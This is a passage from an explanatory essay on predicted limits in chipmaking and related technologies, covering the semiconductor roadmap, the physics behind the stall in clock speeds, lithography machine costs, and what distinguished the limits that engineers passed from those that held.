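| Microprocessor gate 25 nm long | 2007 (2001 edition) | Smallest feature of Intel's 2007 processors was 35 nm |
| Double-gate or fin-shaped transistors | By about 2007 (2001 edition) | 2012 |
| Memory cell of 0.0019 square micrometres | 2016 (2001 edition) | Planned for 2019 in the 2017 edition |

Chip progress did not stop in any of these cases. When chipmakers missed a requirement, they usually accepted more leakage or found the improvement elsewhere. This makes the wall seem less of a barrier than its name implies, and weakens the idea that the roadmap worked as a schedule everyone had to meet. The roadmap's clock speed targets were off by much more.

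Memory chips are the best evidence in the roadmap's favour. Kyu compared the sizes given in successive editions for a DRAM cell, the part of a memory chip that stores one bit. In 2001 the planners had a red brick wall 12 years ahead, and asked for a cell 33 times smaller by 2013. The 2013 edition listed that year's cell as 29 times smaller than the starting point. Researchers had changed the structure of the cell, and Kyu thinks they succeeded "barely in time" because they knew in 2001 that shrinking alone would fail. He puts the typical time from first research to mass production at 12 to 15 years, and high-k insulators took about 12. For a solution that takes that long, two or three years' warning is too little, but a 15-year table allows just enough time.

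Even here the planners were too optimistic. In 2009, after the breakthrough, they called for a cell of 0.0013 square micrometres in 2017, but the figure in the 2017 edition of the roadmap was twice as large.

By Kyu's account, the number of components on a chip doubled about every two years, while the planners' original target was a fourfold rise every three. Over 15 years, the actual rate gives a 180-fold increase and the target rate a thousandfold one. Kyu concludes that cause and effect remain "difficult to demonstrate". The evidence supports a narrower claim, that because of the roadmap, many people started early on problems that a single company might have put off. The people who solved those problems mostly worked for fiercely competing companies.

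### The successor and its obstacles

The last edition of the ITRS appeared in 2015. By then a leading factory cost about $14 billion, according to Kyu, and the price was doubling roughly every four years. Few companies could still afford to follow the schedule, and many chip designers had no factories at all, so a common manufacturing timetable mattered to fewer firms. IEEE, the engineers' professional body, took over the project in May 2016, according to its *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (IRDS), and published the first IRDS edition in 2017. Gargini (2025), who chairs the IRDS, writes in *IRDS Industry Cooperation Update* that it aims to identify trends, needs and possible solutions over 15 years, much as before.

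The wall looked closer in the first edition than it had in 2001. For memory cells, Kyu puts it only four years ahead instead of 12. For processors, *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* (Merritt, 2017) reported the engineers' view that traditional scaling would end by about 2024, meaning that chipmakers could no longer make chips cheaper by moving gates and wires closer together on a flat surface. After that, the engineers expected gains from stacking chips and from new kinds of device. Their forecast was about cost, so it isn't refuted by chipmakers' current plans for finer processes in 2028 and beyond.

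IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS™) 2024 Edition* (2024) has chapters on devices that might replace today's transistors and what keeps the industry from adopting them, and on how to measure structures that engineers can barely see. It also covers the factories themselves, which use large amounts of electricity and fresh water and emit greenhouse gases. The planners used to treat the factories' environmental impact as a matter of social responsibility and cost savings, but now call the issue "mission critical".

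## Why did chip clock speeds stop rising?

A processor's circuits advance one step with each pulse of its clock, a regular electrical signal. Intel's fastest chips ran at 25 megahertz (million pulses per second) in 1989 and at just over 3 gigahertz (GHz, billion pulses per second) in 2002, a rise of more than 40% a year. In late 2004 Intel reached 3.8 GHz and cancelled a planned 4 GHz version. Twenty years later the fastest desktop processors reached about 6 GHz in short bursts, a rise of 2% to 3% a year. Transistors kept shrinking, but their voltage stopped falling with their size, so a faster chip would have produced more heat than buyers would pay to remove.

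### Dennard's scaling rules

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published rules for making a transistor smaller without spoiling it. The designer divides every dimension and the voltage by the same factor, so the electric field inside the transistor, which is voltage divided by distance, stays the same. The chip industry's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2009) calls this "constant field" scaling.

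To see what the rules do for heat, we need the formula for the power that a chip uses when it switches:

power = activity × capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Capacitance measures how much charge the transistors and wires take up for each volt, and activity is the share of them that charge up on an average pulse. Suppose a designer shrinks everything by a factor of 1.4, which is one generation:

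1. The plates of each tiny capacitor have half the area but sit 1.4 times closer together, so the capacitance falls to 0.71 of what it was.
2. Each transistor has half as much charge to move (0.71 of the capacitance at 0.71 of the voltage). Its current falls only to 0.71, so it finishes in 0.71 of the time and the clock can run 1.4 times faster.
3. Power per transistor halves, and twice as many transistors fit into the same area.

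Power per unit area therefore stays the same. If the voltage is held constant while clock speed rises at the same rate, power per unit area doubles with every generation.

| After one 1.4-fold shrink | Voltage falls too | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per transistor | × 0.71 | × 0.71 |
| Voltage squared | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| Frequency | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 1 |
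| Transistors per unit area | × 2 | × 2 |
| Power per unit area | × 1 | × 2 |

Chipmakers were raising clock speeds faster than this. According to the 2007 roadmap's chapter on processors, frequency used to double with each generation. Faster transistors supplied a factor of 1.4, and designers got the other 1.4 by splitting the work into shorter steps, so that less had to be done in each clock pulse. This second gain added heat even under Dennard's rules, and by 2001 the planners had recognised that it was nearly used up. A clock pulse loses its shape if it lasts less than about six to eight switching delays, and the circuits that hold results between steps take up a growing share of each pulse.

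A 200-watt processor with an area of 310 square millimetres, the size the planners assumed for fast chips, gives off about 65 watts per square centimetre, roughly ten times as much as an electric hotplate. Four more generations at a fixed voltage would raise the processor's output to about 1,000 watts per square centimetre.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold. Its speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds that threshold, so lowering the supply voltage alone makes a chip slower. Dennard's rules lower both. But a transistor still leaks some current below its threshold, and that leakage rises exponentially as the threshold is lowered.

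The leak comes from heat. When the transistor is off, an energy barrier separates the electrons in the source from the channel, but heat gives some electrons enough energy to cross it. The share that can cross a barrier of height E is proportional to exp(−E/kT), where kT is the thermal energy. Cutting the leak tenfold therefore requires raising the barrier by kT × ln 10, or about 0.06 electronvolts at room temperature. Each millivolt (mV) applied to the gate changes the barrier by at most 0.001 electronvolts, so lowering the threshold voltage by 60 mV raises the leak up to tenfold.

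This leak is separate from the tunnelling through the gate's insulator, which hafnium compounds reduced. At room temperature, no choice of material or shape gets an ordinary transistor below 60 mV, because the limit depends only on temperature and constants of nature. Many transistors do worse because the silicon under the channel weakens the gate's control. Working chips also run hot, and at 85°C the minimum rises to 71 mV.

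The table shows this effect for a billion transistors that each pass one microamp at the threshold. The currents are illustrative, but the ratios between rows follow from the physics.

| Threshold | Total leakage at 60 mV per tenfold | Total leakage at 100 mV per tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 V | 0.2 milliamps | 0.1 amps |
| 0.3 V | 10 milliamps | 1 amp |
| 0.2 V | 0.5 amps | 10 amps |
| 0.1 V | 22 amps | 100 amps |

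At a supply of about one volt, each amp of leakage current produces about a watt of heat, even when the chip is idle.

Differences between transistors make leakage worse. If half the transistors on a chip come out 60 mV below the intended threshold and half 60 mV above, the first half leak ten times as much as planned and the second half a tenth, so the total is about five times the plan. Slides by the chip designer Naffziger (2006) show chips whose top speeds differed by a factor of 1.25 and whose leakage differed by more than three. The smallest gates on a chip set its leakage and the slowest ones set its speed, so variation both raises leakage and lowers speed. Naffziger also points out that when a designer raises the voltage to reach a target frequency, power rises with the square of the voltage. The higher frequency increases power further, so raising both voltage and frequency by 10%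 raises power by a third.

The 60 mV figure is a hard limit for this kind of switch at a given temperature, but the ceiling on clock speed also depends on how much heat a cooling system can remove and how much customers will pay for one.

### What the forecasters expected

Dennard knew about the leak from the start. The 1974 paper states that behaviour below the threshold "does not scale as desired", and that this is a particular concern for memory chips, which need very low leakage. Voltages were higher then, so there was plenty of room to cut them.

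In 1995 Dennard and two IBM colleagues, Bijan Davari and Ghavam Shahidi, published guidelines for shrinking transistors over the following decade. They explained why the threshold voltage could not keep falling, and expected the problem to stay manageable until 2004, the year Intel gave up on 4 GHz. Jan Rabaey's widely used textbook *Digital Integrated Circuits* warned in both its 1995 and 2003 editions that power was becoming the dominant concern, and that this time no new technology seemed likely to relieve it.

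The industry's roadmap was much less accurate, even though it described the same leakage. The 2001 edition predicted that the fastest on-chip clock would rise from 1.7 GHz in 2001 to 6.7 GHz in 2007 (table reproduced in Kahng 2002). Two years later the planners raised the 2007 forecast to 9.3 GHz. As late as July 2005, Robert Doering of Texas Instruments called the proposed new edition "significantly more aggressive than previous versions" on several key measures of scaling, according to *Chip Industry Entering New Era* (2005). The planners did not cut the frequency forecast until ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2007).

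| Forecast for | 2003 edition | 2007 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 9.3 GHz | 4.7 GHz |
| 2010 | 15.1 GHz | 5.9 GHz |
| 2015 | 33.4 GHz | 8.5 GHz |
| 2018 | 53.2 GHz | 10.7 GHz |

From 2007 onwards the older column grows by about 17% a year and the newer one by about 8%. Even the newer one was too high. IBM did sell a 4.7 GHz server chip in 2007, but Intel's desktop processors that year ran at about 3 GHz, and in 2018 they reached about 5. In ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2011) the planners looked at the latest products and halved the growth rate again, to 4%. (They dated the 8% trend to work done in 2008, although it is already in the 2007 edition.)

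The targets in the 2003 edition were enough to show that something was wrong. ITRS planned for the supply voltage of fast processors to fall from 1.2 volts in 2003 to 0.7 in 2018, while the half-pitch shrank 5.6-fold. Dennard's rules would have required about 0.2 volts, so the planners had already accepted that voltage would lag far behind. They allowed power to double, from 149 to 300 watts, and expected frequency to rise 18-fold on a chip of constant size. By the power formula, the switched capacitance would have to fall to a third of its 2003 level to meet these targets, but simple shrinking would raise the chip's total capacitance 5.6-fold. The targets were therefore consistent only if the share of the chip switching on each pulse fell about 17-fold, even before counting leakage. The frequency figures are for the fastest local clock, so a designer could have run only a very small part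 of the chip at that speed.

The forecasts went wrong because the planners tied clock speed to transistor speed. One working group predicted that transistors would switch 17% faster each year, and in the 2005 edition the planners had the clock rise at the same rate through 2022. In 2007 they kept the 17% for transistors but gave the clock its own, slower trend, citing recent products and a maximum affordable power of 200 watts per chip. That edition's processor chapter says power had already levelled off at around 120 watts because of packaging and cooling costs and concerns about reliability. Earlier editions had treated heat mainly as a reason to avoid splitting the work into too many steps.

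The roadmap presented its numbers as targets, and several of them were in red cells, but a forecast of 53 GHz published a year before clock speeds stalled is still hard to defend. The published voltage forecasts were slipping too. In 2001 the planners expected fast processors to reach 0.5 volts in 2013, and in 2003 they moved that beyond 2018. By 2009 they did not expect even 0.6 volts before 2024. This case supports Ayres's view that experts are usually too optimistic, although the people closest to the transistor physics were not.

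### More cores and specialised circuits

Each new generation gave chipmakers twice as many transistors, but they now had no way to run them all faster. Intel and AMD began selling desktop processors with two cores (complete processing units on one chip) in 2005. In 2007 the planners changed their model of a processor to double the number of cores every other generation, which was closer to what designers were doing.

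A second core helps because of the voltage term in the power formula. If a designer lowers both voltage and frequency by 20%, a core uses 0.8³, or 51%, of its former power. Two such cores use about as much power as the original and can do 1.6 times the work in the same time, if the work can be shared between them. If only half of a program can be shared, it runs about 7% faster on the two slower cores than on the original, and if less than 40% can be shared, it runs more slowly.

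This trade depends on lowering the voltage, so the threshold limits it too. If the voltage and clock speed stay fixed, a chip full of switching transistors still uses 1.4 times as much power per unit area after each shrink. Designers therefore try to keep much of the chip idle at any moment. The 2009 ITRS glossary lists some of their methods under "design equivalent scaling": sleep modes, clock gating (stopping the clock pulse to idle circuits), running parts of the chip at different voltages, and combining different kinds of cores.

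Designers add specialised circuits for the same reason. A general-purpose core spends much of its energy fetching and decoding instructions and moving data, and comparatively little on the calculation itself. A circuit built for one kind of job, such as drawing graphics or compressing video, skips most of that, so it switches less capacitance for each useful result. It takes up area, but shrinking transistors still frees area, and the circuit uses little power when switched off.

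The power limit is easiest to see in phones. The National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) notes that people do not want to hold a hot phone, so an active phone has to stay under a few watts. Designers start with that limit and look for the best performance within it.

### Could a transistor switch on less than 60 millivolts?

Chipmakers have moved closer to the limit with fin-shaped transistors, in which leakage falls tenfold for about every 65 to 70 mV reduction in gate voltage. This let designers lower the supply voltage a little further, but they can't repeat that gain.

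To go below 60 mV, engineers have to change either the temperature or the way electrons enter the channel. A tunnel transistor changes the way they enter. Its source is made of a material with a range of forbidden energies, which blocks the most energetic electrons, the ones that leak over the barrier in an ordinary transistor. The remaining electrons can enter the channel only by tunnelling, and only once the gate voltage has lined up occupied energy levels in the source with empty ones in the channel. The current can therefore start much more abruptly, and researchers have measured less than 60 mV per tenfold change in current in laboratory devices.

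These devices have not reached processors, mainly because few electrons tunnel through, so the current is small. A small current takes longer to charge the connected wires, which makes the chip slow. Flaws in the crystal also let electrons cross when the transistor should be off. Many laboratory devices get below 60 mV only over a narrow range of very small currents, but a useful switch must average below 60 mV over the whole range from off to on.

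Cooling works on any transistor, because the 60 mV is proportional to absolute temperature. In liquid nitrogen, at 77 kelvin, it falls to about 15. The ETA-10, an American supercomputer of the late 1980s, ran its processors in liquid nitrogen, so this is practical where cost hardly matters. But even a perfect refrigerator needs 2.9 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 77 kelvin to room temperature, and real ones need roughly ten. At ten, the chip's own power has to fall to an eleventh for the whole system to break even. At a constant frequency, that means cutting the voltage 3.3-fold, for example from 0.7 to about 0.2 volts.

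The threshold voltage would also have to fall, to well under 0.1 volts. Cooling the chip does not reduce the random differences between transistors, and when leakage rises tenfold for each 15 mV drop in threshold, a transistor whose threshold is 30 mV too low leaks a hundred times as much as its neighbours.

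## What did each escape from a limit cost?

Cooling chips with liquid nitrogen would let chipmakers lower the voltage again, but few customers would pay for the refrigeration. Cost has constrained the other escapes too. A leading lithography machine now costs tens of thousands of times as much as one did in the late 1960s, and a factory for the most advanced chips costs $20–30 billion. For most of that period each transistor still got cheaper, because chipmakers increased transistor density faster than their costs rose. People in the industry disagree about whether transistors are still getting cheaper.

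### Lithography machines

An aligner cost a few thousand dollars in the late 1960s and two to three million in 1994 (Henderson). An ordinary EUV machine costs more than $200 million (Patria.cz, *Nové stroje od ASML jsou moc drahé, tvrdí TSMC*, relaying a Bloomberg report). The high-NA version costs about $400 million (Techzine, *TSMC*, 2026), and the proposed hyper-NA machine could cost more than €700 million (tportal, *Europa ima najnapredniji stroj za proizvodnju čipova na svijetu, ali postoji kvaka*). The prices in the table are not adjusted for inflation.

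| Machine | Price | Finest detail |
|---|---|---|
| Aligner, late 1960s | A few thousand dollars | 10–15 micrometres |
| Aligner, 1994 | $2–3 million | Well under 1 micrometre |
| EUV | Over $200 million | 13 nanometres |
| High-NA EUV | About $400 million | 8 nanometres |
| Hyper-NA EUV (proposed) | Over €700 million | About 5 nanometres |

ASML took $4.59 billion for 17 EUV machines in the third quarter of 2026, or about $270 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). If "a few thousand" means $5,000, prices rose about 28% a year up to 1994 and have risen about 16% a year since.

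Chipmakers still got more for their money. Suppose a $2.5 million machine in 1994 printed lines of 0.5 micrometres. An EUV machine prints lines 38 times finer, so it fits nearly 1,500 times as much detail on the same area, for about 108 times the price. The price per unit of detail would have fallen about 14-fold, even if the newer machine were no faster.

Speed can also justify a higher price. In Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*, ASML tells investors that its newer EUV model prints 220 wafers an hour instead of 160, and that the price rose "commensurate" with the increase in speed. A chipmaker then pays more for the machine but about the same per wafer exposed.

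### What EUV cost to develop

ASML spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years, or about €350 million a year, according to its *EUV lithography systems*. The total cost was higher because others had started long before. Hiroo Kinoshita projected the first EUV images in Japan in the mid-1980s, using mirror research from Russia in the 1970s (Hofman, *Making EUV*, 2022). Volume production began in 2019.

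ASML has since earned the money back. At the company's overall gross margin of 57.5%, about three fiscal quarters like the latest one would cover the €6 billion. IBM spent a billion dollars on X-ray lithography but never got a machine that chipmakers wanted in volume. Judging the cost of escapes by EUV alone leaves out failed attempts like this one.

ASML now spends €4.7 billion a year on research across all its products, according to its *Financial performance*. That is 14.4% of sales, close to the 15% that Robert Doering of Texas Instruments gave for the whole semiconductor industry in 2001. Companies can keep increasing their research budgets without strain as long as sales grow just as fast.

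### When a working machine does not pay

High-NA machines work, but few have sold. ASML recognised revenue from two in 2024 and four in 2025. In April 2026 Kevin Zhang, a senior executive at the chipmaker TSMC, called them "very, very expensive" and said the company could manage without them until 2029.

A rough calculation shows why he could wait. Suppose a chipmaker spreads the price of a $200 million EUV machine over five years and runs it 80% of the time at 220 wafers an hour. The machine exposes about 7.7 million wafers, at $26 each. A $400 million high-NA machine running at the same speed costs $52 per wafer, the same as two passes through the older machine, but it avoids the extra mask, etching and deposition that a second pass needs. If the high-NA machine processes 20% fewer wafers, its cost rises to $65 per wafer, which cancels part of that saving.

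Analysts quoted by tportal say that high-NA machines are still out of service more often than standard ones, and that companies with few older EUV machines can more easily justify buying high-NA ones. That fits Intel's early adoption and TSMC's delay. SemiAnalysis' *ASML dilemma high NA EUV is worse* argued that the hardest problem was economic, and called ASML's goal of shipping 20 high-NA machines a year by 2028 impossible.

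TSMC has since agreed to use the machines from 2030. Techzine reports that the 12-inch masks planned for them could raise output by as much as 40%. A 40% gain would cut the $52 calculated above to $37.

### Rock's law

Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock, is a rule of thumb that the cost of a new chip plant doubles every four years. Kyu attributes the rise to clean rooms, more precise equipment, and the new methods that chipmakers needed as wires became narrower and more numerous.

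The rule has overestimated plant costs lately. Starting from Kyu's figure of $14 billion for 2015, it predicts about $94 billion for 2026, while Patria.cz gives $20–30 billion. Plants differ in size, so the comparison is loose, but size alone doesn't explain such a wide gap.

If the cost of a plant doubles every four years, it grows 19% a year, while the number of components on a chip grew about 41% a year under Moore's law. If a new plant produces the same area of silicon as the old one, the plant's cost per component therefore falls about 16% a year (1.19 ÷ 1.41 = 0.84). The industry's planners counted on a similar decline. Kyu reproduces targets from the 1994 roadmap for the cost of a microprocessor transistor to fall 50-fold between 1995 and 2010, or 23% a year. Doering told a National Academies meeting in 2001 that the latest projection was about 18% a year.

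### Is a transistor still getting cheaper?

The cost of a transistor is the cost of a finished wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it. If density doubles and the wafer costs 20% more, each transistor costs 40% less, but if density and wafer cost both rise by 30%, the cost per transistor does not change.

Handel Jones, a consultant, argued in the early 2010s that the cost of a logic gate (a small group of transistors) had stopped falling at the 28-nanometre generation and would rise in the next two. Intel's executives disagreed and showed investors charts in which the cost per transistor kept falling at 14 and 10 nanometres, because Intel was packing transistors more tightly than usual. In 2022 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that Moore's law was dead and that chip prices would no longer fall. Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, replied that Moore's law was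 alive and well. ASML says that EUV makes further shrinking more affordable.

All of them had something to sell, and outsiders can't easily check their claims because chipmakers keep their yields secret and the price of a wafer includes the manufacturer's profit. Intel's charts also assumed that its 10-nanometre process would work on schedule, but it arrived about three years late. The decline has probably slowed a great deal since 28 nanometres, though the evidence that it has stopped is weaker. One reason for the slowdown is that the memory cells built into processors have nearly stopped shrinking, so a new generation makes only part of the chip denser.

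The cost per chip also depends on how many chips a company sells. Doering warned in 2001 that rising mask costs would eventually make chips produced in small numbers more expensive at the newest sizes than at older ones. If design and masks cost $300 million, they add $3 to each chip when spread over 100 million phones, but $300 when spread over a million industrial controllers.

Customers may still buy a chip that uses less power, even if its transistors are no cheaper. TSMC says its coming A14 process will give up to 15% more performance or use up to 30% less energy, according to IO+'s *Pressure on ASML share price due to postponement of TSMC order* (2026).

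### Paying for capacity in parallel

When engineers add capacity side by side, they lose the main reason costs per unit used to fall. On a 2,000-kilometre optical link with an amplifier about every 80 kilometres, a second fibre needs another 25 or so amplifiers and another full set of transmitters and receivers. The operator saves only on what the two fibres share, chiefly the cable and the trench.

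If traffic grows by 30% a year, it rises almost 14-fold in ten years, and so does an operator's spending if its equipment cost per bit stays the same. To keep spending level, the cost per bit must fall by 23% a year. Coherent receivers and more colours per fibre helped operators achieve such savings, but adding a second identical fibre lowers the cost per bit very little.

While heat-assisted recording was delayed, disk makers added platters, so each drive gained capacity but had more parts to pay for. Chip designers now face the same tradeoff. Techzine reports that TSMC expects modest gains from transistors and larger ones from putting more chips in one package, with ten large chips and twenty stacks of memory by 2028. Nvidia's Vera Rubin has two large chips and eight stacks. The larger package can do far more work, but it also has five times as many large chips to pay for.

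### Eighteen times as many researchers

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured the rising cost in people. They treat growth as the product of two quantities, the number of researchers and the productivity of each:

growth rate = effective researchers × research productivity

For chips, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" assumes the steady growth rate implied by Moore's law, about 35% a year. It counts researchers by dividing the total research spending of chipmakers and equipment suppliers by the wage of highly skilled workers. Spending of $300 million at a wage of $100,000 thus counts as 3,000 researchers, whatever the companies bought with the money.

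By this measure, doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Since the growth rate in the formula stays the same, research productivity must have fallen to less than an eighteenth of its early-1970s level. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) gives the decline as 6.8% a year, which compounds to 18-fold in about 41 years.

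The Register also wrote that each researcher had become 18 times less effective at generating economic value, but the figure is based on percentage growth, which does not measure economic value. The same percentage growth adds more transistors to a chip that already has more of them. According to Kyu, an Intel processor had 275,000 transistors in 1985 and 140 million in 2004, so doubling the later chip added about 500 times as many transistors as doubling the earlier one. At 6.8% a year, doubling the later chip took only about four times as many researchers, so each of them added more than a hundred times as many transistors. Percentage growth is still the right measure for forecasting whether an exponential trend will continue, but it is a poor guide to the value of research.

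The count of researchers is open to criticism too. Companies also spend research money on lower power, better circuit designs and new products, which don't necessarily raise density. Rivals duplicate one another's work as well. Intel and IBM both paid to develop transistors with new gate insulators, and the measure counts both budgets but only one advance. These problems could make the figure of 18 too high if such spending has grown as a share of the total. But the finding that research effort has grown would be wrong only if such spending accounted for most of the increase.

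Rising research effort does not show that a physical wall is close. NBER's *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline* (2017) notes that the same study found falling research productivity in medicine and crop yields, which don't depend on printing lines a few atoms wide. Chip density also kept growing while research productivity fell.

### Fewer firms

By analysts' usual counts, more than twenty companies could make the most advanced chips around 2001. Now only TSMC, Samsung and Intel can. GlobalFoundries, once among the leaders, gave up its 7-nanometre process in 2018. The financial pressure had started earlier. George Scalise, head of the American industry association, told the National Academies meeting that only a few of the traditional chipmakers could still afford new plants, and that no single company could still pay for the move to larger wafers.

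The number of suppliers has also fallen. Henderson's study drew on five companies that made aligners (Canon, GCA, Nikon, Perkin-Elmer and Ultratech), while only ASML makes EUV machines.

The decline in the number of hard disk makers needs a different explanation. Christensen counted 17 makers in 1976 and another 129 that entered the industry by 1995, 109 of which failed. Today only Seagate, Western Digital and Toshiba remain. Most of the failures happened before the superparamagnetic limit was a practical problem, and Christensen blamed them largely on established firms missing the market for smaller drives. A falling number of firms by itself is therefore weak evidence of a physical limit.

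### How a wall becomes economic

Doering thought chipmakers would probably stop shrinking transistors because of the cost, before engineers ran out of ways to do it. Suppose, for example, that each company has to spend $1 billion to get past the next limit, and that this cost doubles every four years, as the cost of a factory does under Rock's law. The whole industry has sales of $50 billion and can spend 15% of that on getting past limits. The table divides that budget by the cost per company to show how many companies the market can support.

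| Year | Cost of an escape, per company | Sales growing 15% a year | Companies supported | Sales growing 4% a year | Companies supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $50 billion | 7.5 | $50 billion | 7.5 |
| 8 | $4 billion | $153 billion | 5.7 | $68 billion | 2.6 |
| 16 | $16 billion | $468 billion | 4.4 | $94 billion | 0.9 |
| 24 | $64 billion | $1,431 billion | 3.4 | $128 billion | 0.3 |

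If the physics and the cost of each escape stay the same, the market can support at least one company for 60 years when sales grow 15% a year, but progress ends after 15 years when they grow 4%.

Both growth rates come from the industry's own history. In 2001 Doering gave 15% as the long-run rate and expected sales to grow from about $200 billion to "an appreciable fraction of a trillion dollars" within ten years. Sales reached about $300 billion in 2011, growing only 4% a year. Over the same decade many chipmakers stopped building leading-edge plants.

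The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because companies can share costs. ASML developed EUV and sells it to every chipmaker that can afford it and is allowed to buy it, so the market has to cover the development cost only once. But chipmakers then depend on a single supplier, which can charge accordingly.

Sales are growing quickly again because of demand for AI chips. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML expects revenue of €44–45 billion for 2026, up about 36% in a year. In its annual report for 2025, the company set a goal of €44–60 billion for 2030. Its customers expect demand for their chips to exceed supply until at least 2028 and are building plants faster. With growth like that, they can afford high-NA machines that looked too expensive in April, but the hyper-NA machine is about ten years away, and its buyers will need the market to still be growing then.

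## What separated the walls that fell from those that held?

Money explains only a small part of the difference. IBM spent a billion dollars on X-ray lithography, which still failed, while the kind of lens that proved the 1977 lithography forecast wrong already existed when experts made the forecast. The table compares seven predicted walls on six possible explanations. "Room" means how much further engineers could push the other terms in the forecast's formula before those terms reached their own limits.

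| Predicted wall | What happened | Hard or conditional | Room in other terms | Substitute in a laboratory | Buyers would pay | Coordinated research | Need met another way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical lithography, 1.44 micrometres (1977) | Passed at the old pace | Conditional | 24-fold | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 193-nanometre light, one exposure, 36 nanometres | Limit stayed; more exposures | Hard | 1.1-fold | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
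| Disks, 36 gigabits per square inch (1997) | Passed at the old pace | Conditional | 6- to 22-fold | Yes | Yes | Partly | Hardly |
| Disks, write field, about 1 terabit per square inch | Passed, much more slowly | Conditional | 20-fold, with heat | Partly | Late | Yes | Yes, more disks |
| One fibre, 50 terabits per second over 2,000 km | Limit stayed per hertz; more colours and fibres | Conditional, near a hard limit | Little, except bandwidth | Yes | Rarely | No | Yes, more fibres |
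| Gate insulator, 1.2 nanometres | Passed, about two years late | Conditional | 6- to 8-fold | Not yet | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Clock speed, about 4 GHz | Limit stayed; more cores | Conditional, resting on a hard limit | Up to 2-fold | Only with extreme cooling | No | Yes | Yes, more cores |

Some of these entries are arguable. Desktop processors now reach 6 GHz in short bursts, so clock speed has technically passed 4 GHz, with growth of 2% to 3% a year. A single fibre has carried more than 50 terabits per second over 2,000 kilometres, but only by using more colours of light.

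### Hard or conditional

Six of the seven limits were conditional. Engineers passed four of those, but the two on fibre and clock speed held. The one hard limit necessarily held too. Calling a limit conditional therefore means only that someone might get past it. The label also depends on how the limit is worded, because the 193-nanometre limit is hard for a single exposure but does not apply to two exposures.

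Hard limits on computing are mostly too far away to matter. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) surveyed limits from manufacturing, energy, space and the theory of algorithms, and found that those derived from physics alone are very loose and that reasonably tight ones are rare. For example, erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 2.85 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A 100-watt chip with a billion logic gates, running at 3 GHz and switching a tenth of its gates each clock cycle, would use about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per switch, more than 100,000 times that minimum. Two estimates from fundamental physics gave Moore's law another 150 and 600 years, while the industry's roadmap at the time gave it 10 to 20.

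A technology that is far below a physical limit may still stop improving. Airliners fly at less than a millionth of the speed of light, and they have not become faster for decades.

The tight limit that Markov found applies to parallel computers. In t steps, a signal can reach only the processors within a distance proportional to t. A flat chip has about t² processors within that distance, and each can do t steps of work, so the total is at most about t³. A job of a billion steps therefore needs about 1,000 steps on a flat chip, however many processors the chip has. In a solid block the total is about t⁴, and the same job needs about 180. The only assumptions are that signals have a top speed and that processors take up space.

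Markov also gives optical lithography as an example of a limit that engineers broke, concluding that "some limits are formulated to be broken". He calculates that 193-nanometre light should not print anything finer than about 69 nanometres (193 ÷ 2.8), and notes that factories used it for generations named 45 to 22 nanometres. But 69 nanometres is the finest pitch, which is the width of one line plus the gap beside it, so the lines themselves can be about 34 nanometres wide. Factories needed more than one exposure to get below that.

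### Room in the other terms

This test fits the table best. Forecasters can turn room into time by dividing it by the old rate of progress:

- In 1977, light of 240 nanometres could in principle print lines 24 times finer than the forecast allowed. At a shrink of √2 every two years, that is about 18 years of progress.
- In 2010 the best 193-nanometre machines resolved 38 nanometres, and a perfect machine working through water would have resolved about 33.5. That left about nine months.
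- In 2000 Thompson and Best of IBM expected longitudinal disks to reach 100 to 200 gigabits per square inch, and perpendicular ones perhaps two to four times as much. Compared with the forecast of 36, that is 6 to 22 times, or four to seven years at 55% a year.
- For clock speed, designers could still split the work into shorter steps. The roadmap's planners had settled on a pulse of 12 switching delays, and the minimum was six to eight. At the old 40% a year, that was worth one or two years, and it would have added heat.

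The write-field limit on disks is hard to explain by how much room was left for improvement. Richter and colleagues' estimate of 20 terabits per square inch left about nine years of growth at the pace of the 2000s, yet growth almost stopped. In lithography, engineers could use the remaining room a little at a time, with a slightly wider lens in each new machine. Heat-assisted recording was of no use to disk makers until the laser, the transducer and the new film all worked together. EUV lithography was late for the same reason. Perpendicular recording also had to be introduced all at once, but disk makers had ten years' warning and decades of research to draw on.

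### A substitute in the laboratory

Almost every case already had a working alternative, so this test does very little to separate the walls that fell from those that held. Electron beams had drawn 10-nanometre features in the 1960s but did not replace light. Liquid nitrogen had cooled a commercial supercomputer before clock speeds stalled. The gate insulator was the opposite case, because nobody had a working transistor with a high-k insulator and a metal gate when the roadmap marked its cells red, yet Intel was selling one by 2007.

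Laboratory results are more useful for judging when a substitute will be ready. High-k insulators took about 12 years from the start of research to mass production, and perpendicular recording and EUV each took about 30. A substitute that has only just worked for the first time will probably arrive too late for a wall five years away.

### Would buyers pay?

Buyers' refusal to pay explains why clock speeds stalled, since Intel could have sold a 4 GHz chip to anyone willing to cool it. It also explains the fate of Concorde and some of Western Digital's delay in heating its disks. But willingness to pay doesn't help if a technology doesn't work well enough, as X-ray lithography shows. Willingness to pay can also change quickly. TSMC reversed its view on paying for high-NA machines within five months, between spring and autumn 2026.

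### Coordinated research

Coordination within an industry does not distinguish the walls that fell from those that held. The roadmap's planners worked together on the gate insulator, which engineers replaced, and on clock speed, which stalled. Disk makers had a consortium both when they passed the 1997 limit and when they missed their targets for heat-assisted drives.

### Another way to meet the need

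Limits stayed in place or fell late where buyers could easily get what they wanted another way. For example, operators lit a second fibre, and chipmakers added cores.

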